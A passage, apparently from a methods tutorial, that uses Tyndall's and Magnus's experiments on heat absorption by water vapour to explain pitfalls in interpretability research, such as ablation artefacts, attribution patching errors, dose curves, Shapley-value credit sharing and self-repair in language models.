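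To test whether moisture on the tube's walls was causing the absorption, Tyndall measured humid air at different pressures. At 5 inches of mercury, a sixth of normal atmospheric pressure, it absorbed 16 units. At 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 inches it absorbed 32, 49, 64, 82 and 98 units, almost exactly in proportion to the pressure. Dew would have formed only above some threshold, and at 5 inches the tube held less than a sixth of the vapour needed to saturate it. This rules out dew but not a thinner film of water, since the water clinging to a dry surface can also increase in proportion to the vapour around it.

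Tyndall addressed both kinds of moisture with an experiment in the open air. He put a hot cube opposite the thermopile, with no tube or salt plates between them, and let air rise through the gap from a brass cylinder. When wet quartz in the cylinder moistened the air, the needle moved 5 degrees in the direction of less heat. When calcium chloride dried the air, the needle moved 10 degrees the other way.

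The seven air samples came from places including Hyde Park, Epsom racecourse and a beach on the Isle of Wight. Tyndall also passed air through the smoke of smouldering brown paper. Thick smoke blocked heat, but he concluded that the soot in London air blocked only a minute fraction of the heat that the vapour blocked. He could use these samples to answer the objection about dirty air, but not to detect a fault in the instrument, because he tested them all with the same one.

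### Magnus repeats the experiment

In his own version of the open-tube experiment, reported in *On the Diathermancy of Dry and Moist Air* (1863), Magnus blew in dry and moist air alternately, many hundreds of times, and never saw moist air absorb more than dry air. (Diathermancy is the ability to let radiant heat through.) Any movement of the needle indicated that moist air had warmed the side of the thermopile facing the tube.

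Magnus then switched off the heat source, and the needle still moved. There was no heat to absorb, so the movement had to come from the apparatus. A small flame held at the end of the tube showed that air was escaping towards the thermopile. He concluded that water from the moist air condensed on the thermopile and warmed it, while dry air evaporated the water and cooled it. This also explained why the needle drifted back to its starting position when he kept blowing.

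Magnus had found a real fault, but it could not have produced Tyndall's result. Condensation warms the thermopile, so moist air would have seemed to let more heat through, but Tyndall saw less heat arrive. Any condensation would therefore have made the effect look smaller. Tyndall's needle also held its new position, while Magnus's drifted back. Tyndall had already noticed that blowing air in forcefully disturbed the readings, so he used a pump to draw it through gently. Magnus admitted that he couldn't remember whether dry or moist air had moved the needle in Tyndall's demonstration.

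The two men also disagreed about dry air. Magnus had measured an absorption of about 11 per cent, in an apparatus where the gas touched the heated surface. Tyndall thought the gas was simply cooling the surface. When he let dry air touch his own heat source, 8 inches of air produced a reading of 50 units. When a vacuum separated the air from the source, 33 inches produced 1 unit. Hydrogen touching the source produced 65. Magnus's figures for air and hydrogen were in the ratio of 50 to 64, so close to Tyndall's 50 to 65 that Tyndall thought the match partly accidental.

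Magnus replied that Tyndall's source heated the air from the side, which makes air circulate, while his own heated it from above, so the warm air stayed at the top. He filled and emptied the section nearest the source and found no difference in the heat that reached the thermopile. This was a fair answer to the charge of cooling, but he still had to explain the absorption he had measured for dry air. His new value was lower, though still several per cent, and the absorption almost disappeared when he used two salt plates. Since dry air is almost transparent to this heat, something in the apparatus must have produced most of the apparent absorption, even if Tyndall had not identified it correctly.

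### Was the measured effect too large?

Water vapour absorbs radiant heat, so Tyndall was right about the cause. But he could have overestimated the effect if the salt plates were damper than they looked and absorbed some of the heat.

Tyndall measured 6.1 per cent absorption with the plates and 4.2 per cent without them, which allows a rough check. From the distances he gives, the vapour in the open tube filled a stretch a little over half as long as the closed tube, yet it absorbed about two-thirds as much. The closed tube therefore absorbed less per inch than the open one, when it should have absorbed far more if damp plates had produced most of the 6.1 per cent. The measurements come from different days, probably with different humidity, so the plates may still have contributed a little.

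### The same kinds of fault in a neural network

A researcher who edits a network's internal values can also mistake a disturbance caused by the edit for the effect of a component. Tyndall described a physical example in 1864. Air rushing into an empty tube warms up and heats the walls. This moved the needle 7 degrees in a polished brass tube, and 56 degrees when the tube contained a ring of black paper an inch and a half wide. There was no distant heat source, so the ring was radiating heat that Tyndall had created by filling the tube.

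In a network, the equivalent is an edit that produces values the later layers never receive in normal use. Those layers' response may then show only how they handle unusual input. Taking the replacement values from a real run reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because two values can each be ordinary yet never occur together. A researcher can check whether the values in later layers stay within the range seen with ordinary prompts. Another control is a sham edit, which changes the network by the same amount but leaves the suspected property alone, so any effect it has comes from the disturbance.

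Patching a single direction can create a false effect in a less obvious way, which Makelov and colleagues describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose two numbers describe a component's state. The first differs between the failing run and the normal one, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is the same in both runs. The failing run has the state a = (1, 0) and the normal run has b = (−1, 0). Now let the researcher patch the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

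b + (a·v − b·v)v = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch has changed the second number from 0 to 1, a value it had in neither run. If this change makes the model fail, the researcher may conclude that v carries the cause, although the network never used v that way.

The researcher can detect this problem by copying the component's whole state. The normal run then has the state (1, 0), which affects later layers in the same way as (−1, 0), so the output doesn't change. A direction should not normally have a larger effect than the whole component that contains it. The researcher can also remove from v the part that doesn't affect later layers and patch again. In this example, that leaves the direction (0, 1). The two runs have the same value along it, so the effect disappears.

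Learned features introduce their own error. To find them, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a list of internal values x as a few active features and then rebuilds the list from them. The rebuilt list x̂ is never exact, so x = x̂ + e, where e is the error. If a researcher removes a feature's contribution f by passing on x̂ − f, the network also loses e. One control compares the result with a run that receives x̂ unedited, which measures the feature's effect in a network that has already lost e. Another adds the error back and passes on x̂ − f + e, which equals x − f, so it measures the feature's effect in the original network.

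Searching through many components can also produce an impressive result by chance. Suppose a model fails on average on 20 of 100 prompts, and a researcher ablates 1,000 components, one at a time, that have no effect on that rate. Each ablation still changes the wording of the replies, so the number of failures varies. If the counts vary as independent draws would, the lowest will typically be about 8, and that component would seem to cause more than half of the failures. On fresh prompts, the count would return to about 20. To control for this, the researcher can choose the component on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, as Jalal-Kamali did with Llama. The layer and the number of features to remove must also be chosen on the first set.

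Finally, an ablation may remove the failure only because it damages the model generally. For example, a model that can no longer write a coherent reply will also stop flattering its users. To check for this, a researcher can compare the ablation with other removals, as Li and Subramani did, and also measure its effect on matched cases without the failure.

### A search for grammar detectors

Hardy and Padó (2026) combined several of these controls in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* They asked whether language models contain features that respond specifically to broken grammar and make such sentences less likely. They tested six models, from the old and small GPT-2 to a version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The pairs covered 13 kinds of grammatical rule.

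For each feature, Hardy and Padó subtracted its average activity on the grammatical sentences from its average activity on the ungrammatical ones. They set the features with the highest scores, 15 of them in GPT-2, to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen features. They measured how each sentence's log probability changed from a baseline run that already included the sparse autoencoder's error.

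A set of features counted as a detector if it met three criteria in the same layer. Removing it had to make ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than the random removal did. Removing it also had to leave the likelihood of grammatical sentences almost unchanged, with an average change within 0.05 and not significantly different from the control. Finally, the removal had to favour ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones. Hardy and Padó tested thirteen rules in six models, or 78 combinations, and counted a combination as a pass if any of the four layers they examined in that model met all three criteria.

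| Criterion | Combinations that pass, out of 78 | Of these, also pass the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences become more likely | 61 | 59 |
| Grammatical sentences hardly change | 19 | 12 |
| The removal favours ungrammatical sentences | 30 | 15 |
| All three in the same layer | 4 | 1 |

With only the first criterion, Hardy and Padó could have reported grammar detectors in most of the combinations. The results for one rule in GPT-2 show why that would have been wrong. The rule concerns sentences in which a question word stands in for a missing phrase, as in "What did she buy?". Removing the selected features made ungrammatical sentences about 81 per cent more probable, compared with 5 per cent for random features. But it also made grammatical sentences 23 per cent more probable. The selected features therefore affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in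 general, though they affect ungrammatical ones more. Removing only the highest-scoring feature instead of 15 did not solve this problem.

The only full success, in GPT-2, is uncertain. In a separate breakdown, Hardy and Padó chose, for each rule, the layer that met the most criteria, and no rule in GPT-2 met all three.

But the third criterion is flawed, because its formula compares the probabilities of the two sentences after the removal when it should compare how much each has changed. A model that starts with a strong preference for the grammatical sentence can therefore fail however selective the features are. For agreement between words such as "these" and their nouns, the removal was fairly selective, raising the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by 0.05. The combination still fails because GPT-2 preferred the grammatical sentences afterwards.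 For the rules on words such as "ever", the combination passes because GPT-2 favoured the ungrammatical sentences by 3.90 after the removal, but GPT-2 also favoured them by 3.82 after the random removal.

Correcting this would probably help some combinations meet the third criterion, but 59 of the 78 also fail the second. The second criterion is easier to meet with a small sample, because it partly depends on finding no significant difference. Hardy and Padó could have required the whole margin of error to lie within 0.05 of zero, which is harder to achieve with little data. Their result still counts against grammar detectors of the kind they looked for, although the autoencoders may have missed them or the models may spread the detection over several layers.

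### How many trials are enough

Tyndall and Magnus each repeated the open-tube experiment hundreds of times and got opposite results. Repetition does not correct a fault that is present every time, though it reduces errors that vary between trials. Those errors matter most when the failure is rare.

Suppose a model fails on 2 per cent of prompts, and a researcher believes that removing a component cuts this to 1 per cent. A common standard is to accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, in either direction, and to require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials for each version of the model is then approximately

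n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.01, n is about 2,300 trials of each version, or 4,600 in all. The researcher would expect about 46 failures before the removal and 23 after it. With only 100 trials of each version, the expected counts are 2 and 1, too few to tell the two rates apart reliably. Even 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

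Detecting a large effect takes far fewer trials. The same formula gives 29 per version for a fall from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, so Jalal-Kamali's 50 requests in each half were enough to show that removing the direction in Llama reduced derails.

Running both versions on the same prompts can also reduce the number of prompts needed. If the removal prevents some failures and never creates new ones, about 780 prompts are enough to detect the fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the advantage disappears and the number returns to about 2,300.

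A search through many components needs more data. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5 per cent while testing 1,000 components, a researcher can divide the significance threshold for each one by 1,000. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 4.06, and each component needs about 7,100 trials. Screening the components on a small set of prompts and then testing the few best candidates on a large new set usually takes fewer trials.

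These numbers assume independent trials. Researchers often collect many answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of r between them, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 answers to each of 23 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,300 answers are equivalent to only about 210 independent trials. Adding new prompts would increase the effective number much more than collecting further answers to the old ones.

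## Changing the amount of the component

A removal test compares a system that has all of a component with one that has none. Tyndall also let gas into his tube a little at a time and measured how the absorption grew. The resulting *dose curve* shows how much difference each added amount makes, which for Tyndall's gases depended heavily on how much was already in the tube.

### Tyndall's two tables

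Tyndall chose olefiant gas, now called ethylene, which in one run absorbed about 81 per cent of the heat. He first added it in steps of 1 inch of mercury pressure. The last column below gives predictions, not Tyndall's own, from a simple law fitted to his result at 1 inch. The next part explains the law.

| Pressure (inches) | Needle (degrees) | Heat absorbed (units) | Prediction of one exponential (units) |
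|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 58.2 | 123 | 154 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 157 | 231 |
| 10 | 62.2 | 192 | 298 |
| 20 | 66.0 | 227 | 308 |

Twenty inches of ethylene absorbed only two and a half times as much as one inch. Tyndall reasoned that the first inch had already stopped many of the rays that the gas can absorb, so each later inch had fewer left to absorb. If so, when the amount of gas is too small to use up those rays, absorption should be proportional to the amount.

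He tested this with measures of 1/50 of a cubic inch, each of which raised the pressure by about 1/367 of an inch. One measure absorbed 2.2 units, ten absorbed 22.0, and fifteen absorbed 33.5, close to the 33.0 that proportionality predicts. At 1 inch, the same rule predicts 807 units, more than twice the heat that came through the empty tube, but he had measured 90.

### Why absorption levels off

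For rays of a single wavelength, every thin layer of gas absorbs the same fraction of whatever reaches it. If n is the amount of gas and k measures how strongly it absorbs that wavelength, then

absorbed fraction = 1 − exp(−kn)

When kn is small, the fraction of heat absorbed is almost equal to kn, so doubling the gas nearly doubles the heat absorbed. When kn is 3, the gas absorbs 95 per cent of the heat, and doubling it adds less than 5 percentage points. The gas is then close to *saturation*, the state in which adding more barely changes the effect.

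This law explains the general shape of Tyndall's results but not the numbers. The last column of the table assumes that 308 units of heat came through the empty tube, as in another of his runs. By 4 inches the law predicts far too much absorption. Fitting k to the tiny measures instead gives about 286 units at 1 inch, three times the amount he measured.

The reason is that a gas absorbs at many separate wavelengths, called lines, and k differs enormously between them. Even within the narrowest bands that climate calculations use, it varies by orders of magnitude, as *Addressing nonlinearities in Monte Carlo* (2016) points out. The total absorption is therefore an average of many exponentials:

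absorbed fraction = Σ wᵢ[1 − exp(−kᵢn)]

Here wᵢ is the share of the heat at wavelength i. Suppose half the heat has k = 10 and half has k = 0.1. At n = 0.01 the gas absorbs 4.8 per cent, and a single exponential with the average k of 5.05 gives almost the same figure, 4.9 per cent. At n = 1 the gas absorbs 55 per cent, because it absorbs nearly all of the heat with k = 10 but only about 10 per cent of the heat with k = 0.1. The single exponential gives 99 per cent.

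A value of k fitted at one dose is therefore wrong at others. *Passive LWIR Hyperspectral Ranging via Transmittance Extraction and Distance Alignment* (2026) shows this for infrared light crossing open air. A coefficient fitted at 200 metres makes the air seem too transparent at shorter distances and too opaque at longer ones.

Carbon dioxide has an especially regular spread of k. At the centre of its main band, a metre of surface air is virtually opaque, while at the edges the whole depth of the atmosphere is virtually transparent. Romps, Seeley and Edman explain in *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm* (2022) that the wavelengths in between are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of k. Each doubling of the gas therefore makes a similar-sized set of further wavelengths opaque and reduces the heat escaping to space by about 4 watts per square metre, even though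 the band centre is already opaque.

A scarce gas may seem powerful for its quantity because its effect still rises steeply as more is added. To tell whether the gas is actually stronger, a researcher has to compare gases at the same concentration. *Analytical Models of Instantaneous Radiative Forcing across Opacity Regimes* (Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus, 2025) compares carbon dioxide with the refrigerant CFC-12 at about 495 parts per trillion, the concentration of CFC-12 in the air. At that level, each gas has an effect proportional to its amount, but the effect of CFC-12 is much larger because its molecules absorb more strongly on average.

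### The scale can bend the curve

Tyndall's dial readings would have exaggerated how much the absorption levelled off, so he converted the degrees into units of heat. Moving the needle from 60 to 61 degrees took about twenty times as much heat as moving it from 11 to 12. Between 1 and 20 inches of ethylene, the reading rose from 56 to 66 degrees, or 18 per cent, while the absorption rose by 152 per cent. The readings for the tiny measures did not need converting, because each degree up to about 36 represented the same amount of heat.

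Researchers who study networks face the same problem when they choose between probability and log-odds. If p is the probability of a failure, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). When p falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability drops by only 0.009, but the log-odds drop by 2.3. Log-odds, like the logits discussed earlier, can therefore show a contribution that is hard to see in the probability. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the probability, since a model that fails 99 per cent of the time is hardly better than one that fails 99.9 per cent of the time.

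The choice also affects whether a failure seems to have a threshold. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) added a direction to the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B to make it answer questions as, for example, a psychopath would. They also put up to 128 sample answers in the prompt. In their model of the results, the strength of the direction and the number of examples contribute separately to the log-odds, and the direction's contribution is proportional to its strength. The model's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

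Suppose the log-odds start at −6 and rise by 1 with each unit of strength. The first two units raise the probability from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent, while going from 5 to 7 units raises it from 27 to 73 per cent. On a graph of probability, the effect seems to switch on near a strength of 6, although each unit adds the same amount to the log-odds.

### Doses inside a network

In training data, a dose is a number of documents, such as the count of poisoned ones. Inside a network, it is usually a multiplier on a direction. If h is the list of internal values and v a direction of length one, researchers can vary the dose in two ways:

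steering: h + αv

partial ablation: h − β(h·v)v

Steering adds the same amount along v to every prompt, while partial ablation scales the component already there. Setting β = 0 leaves that component unchanged, β = 0.5 halves it, β = 1 removes it and β = −1 doubles it. A prompt with no component along v will therefore respond to steering but not to partial ablation, so the two methods can give different curves for the same direction.

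Researchers often reduce such a curve to one number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, plots the average difference between the logits of two answers, and takes the slope of the best-fitting straight line. It also reports the share of prompts that move the wrong way, which the average does not show. If 80 prompts move by +2 and 20 by −2, the average is still +1.2.

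A slope is also misleading when the curve isn't roughly straight. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model with directions meant to represent five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose until the output suddenly broke down. For eagerness to use tools, medium doses made performance worse and high doses produced a stable but different behaviour. For persistence and attitude to risk, larger doses suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, and no other behaviour replaced it.

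*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found that even a comparison between two settings can reverse with the dose. Pinto steered models in ordinary chat and while they worked as agents, then divided the effect in agent work by the effect in chat. For one direction in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 10 at one dose and 0.8 at another. The direction reached half its full effect at a dose of about 21 in agent work and 33 in chat. At low doses, the effect had started to rise in agent work but not in chat, which made the ratio very large. Reporting the half-effect dose for each setting avoids this problem.

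But a midpoint can also be misleading if the sweep includes doses high enough to make the output incoherent. With OLMo-2-7B working as an agent, the measured response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as the output lost coherence. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to these points put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the one for chat, although the agent's response actually crossed one half at a dose 3.6 units lower than the chat response did. Pinto excluded the result.

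### Estimating a removal from a slope

Testing every component separately can take too long. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla produces 2.7 billion neuron values on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Activation patching would need a separate run for each value.

*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation. If M is the measured behaviour, a the component's present value and a′ its replacement, then

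estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The *gradient* ∂M/∂a is the slope of the dose curve at the present dose. The method assumes that this slope stays the same between the present dose and the replacement.

Suppose a component at dose x contributes 1 − exp(−x), and x is now 3. The slope at that dose is exp(−3), or about 0.05. Multiplying the slope by the dose gives an estimate of 0.15 for the effect of removing the component entirely, but the true effect is 0.95. The same method starting from x = 0, where the slope is 1, gives an estimate of 3 for the effect of adding the full dose, which is too high.

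Both errors appear in Tyndall's data. The slope for tiny amounts of ethylene, extended to 1 inch, gives an absorption of 807 units, which is impossible. Between 10 and 20 inches, each inch added an average of 3.5 units. At that rate, removing all 20 inches would reduce the absorption by 70 units, but the true figure is 227.

*Integrated gradients* corrects this by averaging the slope at K points between the two values:

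estimated change = (a′ − a) · (1/K) Σ ∂M/∂a, taken at a + ((k − ½)/K)(a′ − a) for k = 1 to K

In the example, integrating the slope from 0 to 3 gives the true value of 0.95, and approximating the integral from the slope at ten points gives 0.947. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also divides the path into ten steps.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a term for the curve's bend, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H holds the second derivatives of M. In the example, this raises the estimate from 0.15 to 0.37, and applying the correction in five shorter steps raises it to 0.90. A single large step can also overshoot. If the component is added starting from x = 0, the corrected estimate is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which has the wrong sign.

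Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, deals with two causes of missed components. The first is saturated attention. A head that gives nearly all its attention to one token hardly responds to small changes, so the gradient is close to zero even when a full replacement would redirect its attention. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly, from w to w′, and uses the gradient only for later steps, which gives the estimate (w′ − w) · ∂M/∂w.

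The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises M by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers. If the slope overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1. AtP* blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so the two effects can't cancel in every estimate.

### How accurate the estimates are

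Zhang and Wang compared several methods against true activation patching. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects in each case and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One bend correction | Five smaller corrections | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
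|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow to run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |

In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. The correction for Pythia overshot, as in the example. The Gemma result is harder to explain, because the last two methods should approach the true effect with enough steps, yet they leave almost the same large error. Either they need many more steps for this task, or their estimates differ from the reference measurements in something besides the bend of the curve.

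Other tests also give mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects. It also infers from the line of best fit that the estimates were about double the true effects, but random scatter in the estimates would flatten that line even if they had no consistent bias. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, the estimates for π0.5 had a correlation of 0.09 with the true effects. For changes to words about direction, the estimates had the wrong sign.

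A researcher can use a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, made 256 exact measurements per layer. They used some to find the typical error and added it to the estimates they had not checked. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was riskier. It cut the error in average effects by at least 75 per cent on factual questions, but raised it by 52 per cent when Qwen2.5 did the name task. Slopes are therefore useful for choosing candidates, but showing that one component causes a failure still requires removing it.

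### What a smooth dose curve can prove

A disturbance or chance can easily produce a difference between two measurements, but is less likely to produce an orderly change over many doses, with opposite doses having opposite effects. The evidence is stronger still if the researcher predicted the curve. Tyndall's explanation of his first table implied that the effect of tiny amounts of gas would be proportional to the amount, and he then confirmed this.

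But an artefact can also grow smoothly with the amount of the component, as the effect of a film of water on Tyndall's tube might have done. The effect of pushing a network in any direction can grow in the same way. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, and compared its directions with random ones at every strength. The random directions also had effects that varied with the strength. In the model Gemma, directions taken from critical roles did better than the random ones at a strength of 1,000, and their lead was greatest at 2,000.

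A smooth curve also can't show that the component affects only the behaviour under study. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering varied systematically with the dose, but a direction for sadness also changed how the model represented anger. To find such side effects, the researcher has to plot other behaviours against the same doses.

A flat curve doesn't rule a component out either, because another component may be producing the same effect. Gradually turning down one of two smoke alarms makes no difference to whether people hear an alarm until someone disconnects the other.

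## Dividing an effect among components that overlap

Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some of the same wavelengths. The drop in absorption when one gas is removed understates how much that gas absorbs, because the other still absorbs some of the heat at those wavelengths. Measuring each gas alone overstates its share, because both gases get full credit for heat that either could absorb. Shares that add up to 100 per cent require a rule for dividing the overlap.

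### Shares of the greenhouse effect

Schmidt, Ruedy and colleagues (2010), in *Attribution of the present-day total greenhouse effect*, calculated each absorber's share of the greenhouse effect for the whole atmosphere. They used the radiation code from a NASA climate model, set it to conditions of about 1980 and held the climate fixed. They measured the effect as the infrared leaving the ground minus the infrared leaving the top of the atmosphere, about 155 watts per square metre. They removed each absorber in turn, then ran the code with each absorber alone.

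| Absorber | Lost when removed (%) | Absorbed alone (%) | Share after dividing overlaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour | 39.0 | 61.9 | 50 |
| Clouds | 14.5 | 36.3 | 25 |
| Carbon dioxide | 14.0 | 24.6 | 19 |
| Everything else | 4.9 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Sum | 72.4 | 132.0 | 101, from rounding |

Removing water vapour and carbon dioxide together reduces the heat absorbed by 57.6 per cent, although the reductions from removing each separately add up to only 53.0. The extra 4.6 points are heat that either gas could absorb but nothing else in the air could. The full overlap between the two gases is 7.4 points, because water vapour alone absorbs 61.9 per cent and carbon dioxide alone 24.6, a sum of 86.5, but together they absorb only 79.1. Of that overlap, 2.8 points are heat that clouds or the minor absorbers could also absorb.

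Schmidt and colleagues split each overlap equally to get the last column. If two absorbers could stop the same heat, each gets half of it, and if three could, each gets a third. They call this the obvious allocation, but they could have chosen a different one, as with the taxi fare.

The model's clouds cover 58 per cent of the sky, compared with about 66 per cent in satellite observations, and hold back less infrared than real clouds do. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that such biases could change the final shares by up to 5 per cent. The shares also depend on the conditions, and under a cloudless sky carbon dioxide accounts for 24 per cent and water vapour for 67 per cent.

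The calculation is still precise enough to refute a well-known claim. In 1991 the atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen wrote that water vapour and low, layered clouds produce 98 per cent of the greenhouse effect and carbon dioxide less than 2. Carbon dioxide's share must be larger than that however the overlaps are divided, because removing it alone would reduce the absorption by 14 per cent. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that Lindzen confused the effect of all the carbon dioxide with the effect of doubling it, which is roughly 2 per cent of the total.

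### The Shapley value

The equal split is an instance of a general rule that the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Suppose the components join the system one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever changes when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders. With n components, the *Shapley value* of component i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [E(those before i, plus i) − E(those before i)]

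where the sum runs over all n! orders and E is the measured effect, as before.

The table is enough to calculate Shapley values for the two gases, with the clouds and minor absorbers always in place. The atmosphere absorbs 42.4 per cent with neither gas, 86.0 with only water vapour, 61.0 with only carbon dioxide and 100 with both. Water vapour adds 43.6 percentage points if it comes first and 39.0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 41.3. Carbon dioxide adds 18.6 or 14.0, which gives 16.3. The two values sum to 57.6, the amount lost when both gases are removed.

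These figures are lower than the published 50 and 19 because the clouds and minor absorbers were added first, so all the absorption they share with the gases was assigned to them. Averaging over every order in which the four groups can be added removes that advantage. This requires the absorption of all 16 combinations of the groups, and the experiments provide 14. The two missing combinations are water vapour with the minor absorbers, and carbon dioxide with clouds. Based on the overlaps that Schmidt and colleagues estimate, the first pair would absorb 68.3 to 69.0 per cent and the second 54.9 to 55.6. The midpoints of these ranges give Shapley values of 49.8 for water vapour, 24.7 for clouds, 18.8 for carbon dioxide and 6.7 for the minor absorbers, which round to the published shares.

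The two methods match because averaging over orders also splits shared heat equally. If exactly three absorbers can stop the same heat, whichever joins first gets the credit for it. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit on average. The second way of dividing the taxi fare in the first section, stretch by stretch among those still in the car, was also a Shapley value.

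People who divide costs like the rule because it follows from a few conditions that sound fair. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides a server's energy use among the requests it handles together, lists four:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable components get equal shares.
- A component that never changes anything gets nothing.
- When someone adds two effects together, each component's shares in them add too.

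Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. *Compositional RL* (2026) uses it to credit language models that reason as a team, and interprets a model's Shapley value as its average usefulness across the teams it might join.

### Different faults, equal shares

Suppose a model fails on 40 of 100 prompts, but with both parts A and B removed, it fails on none. The two parts could produce the failures in several ways.

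| Arrangement | Failures with A only | With B only | With both | Removal effect of A | Addition effect of A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Both parts are necessary | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Each part causes half | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The Shapley value is 20 in every row, but repairing only part A has a different effect in each. In the first row nothing improves, in the second the failures stop, and in the third they fall by half. The Shapley value averages the removal effect and the addition effect, so it doesn't show the removal effect alone, which is what a developer repairing part A needs to know.

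In the first row, ablating one part at a time would wrongly suggest that neither contributes to the effect, as with the two smoke alarms. Ablating both together would reveal the mistake.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Something close to the first row happens in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three *name-mover* heads that write the correct name into the output, and eight *backup* heads.

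In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers gone, and looked for heads whose effect grew. Given one known backup and one other head chosen at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time. The best of the standard attribution methods they applied to the intact model does so 67 per cent of the time. A ranking based on which heads are active together, which also needs no removal, reaches 93 per cent, but removing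 the heads it picks out reproduces the effect of removing the known backups less closely. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage as losing the name movers, their own method did no better than chance at finding the backups. The backups therefore became more important in response to losing the name movers specifically, rather than to general damage. On a wider set of tasks, though, their ranking agreed only weakly with the repair they measured, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

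This kind of compensation, or *self-repair*, also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer, with every other part held at its normal value. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the other parts are free to respond.

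The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect, even though later layers also lost whatever information they took from it. In the middle layers, the rest of the network compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so removing a layer that contributed 1.0 directly would lower the answer's score by only about 0.3. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers of neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

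Self-repair is less consistent for single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a special task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the rest of the model more than made up for the missing head, so the model predicted the next token better without it.

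### Overlap or compensation?

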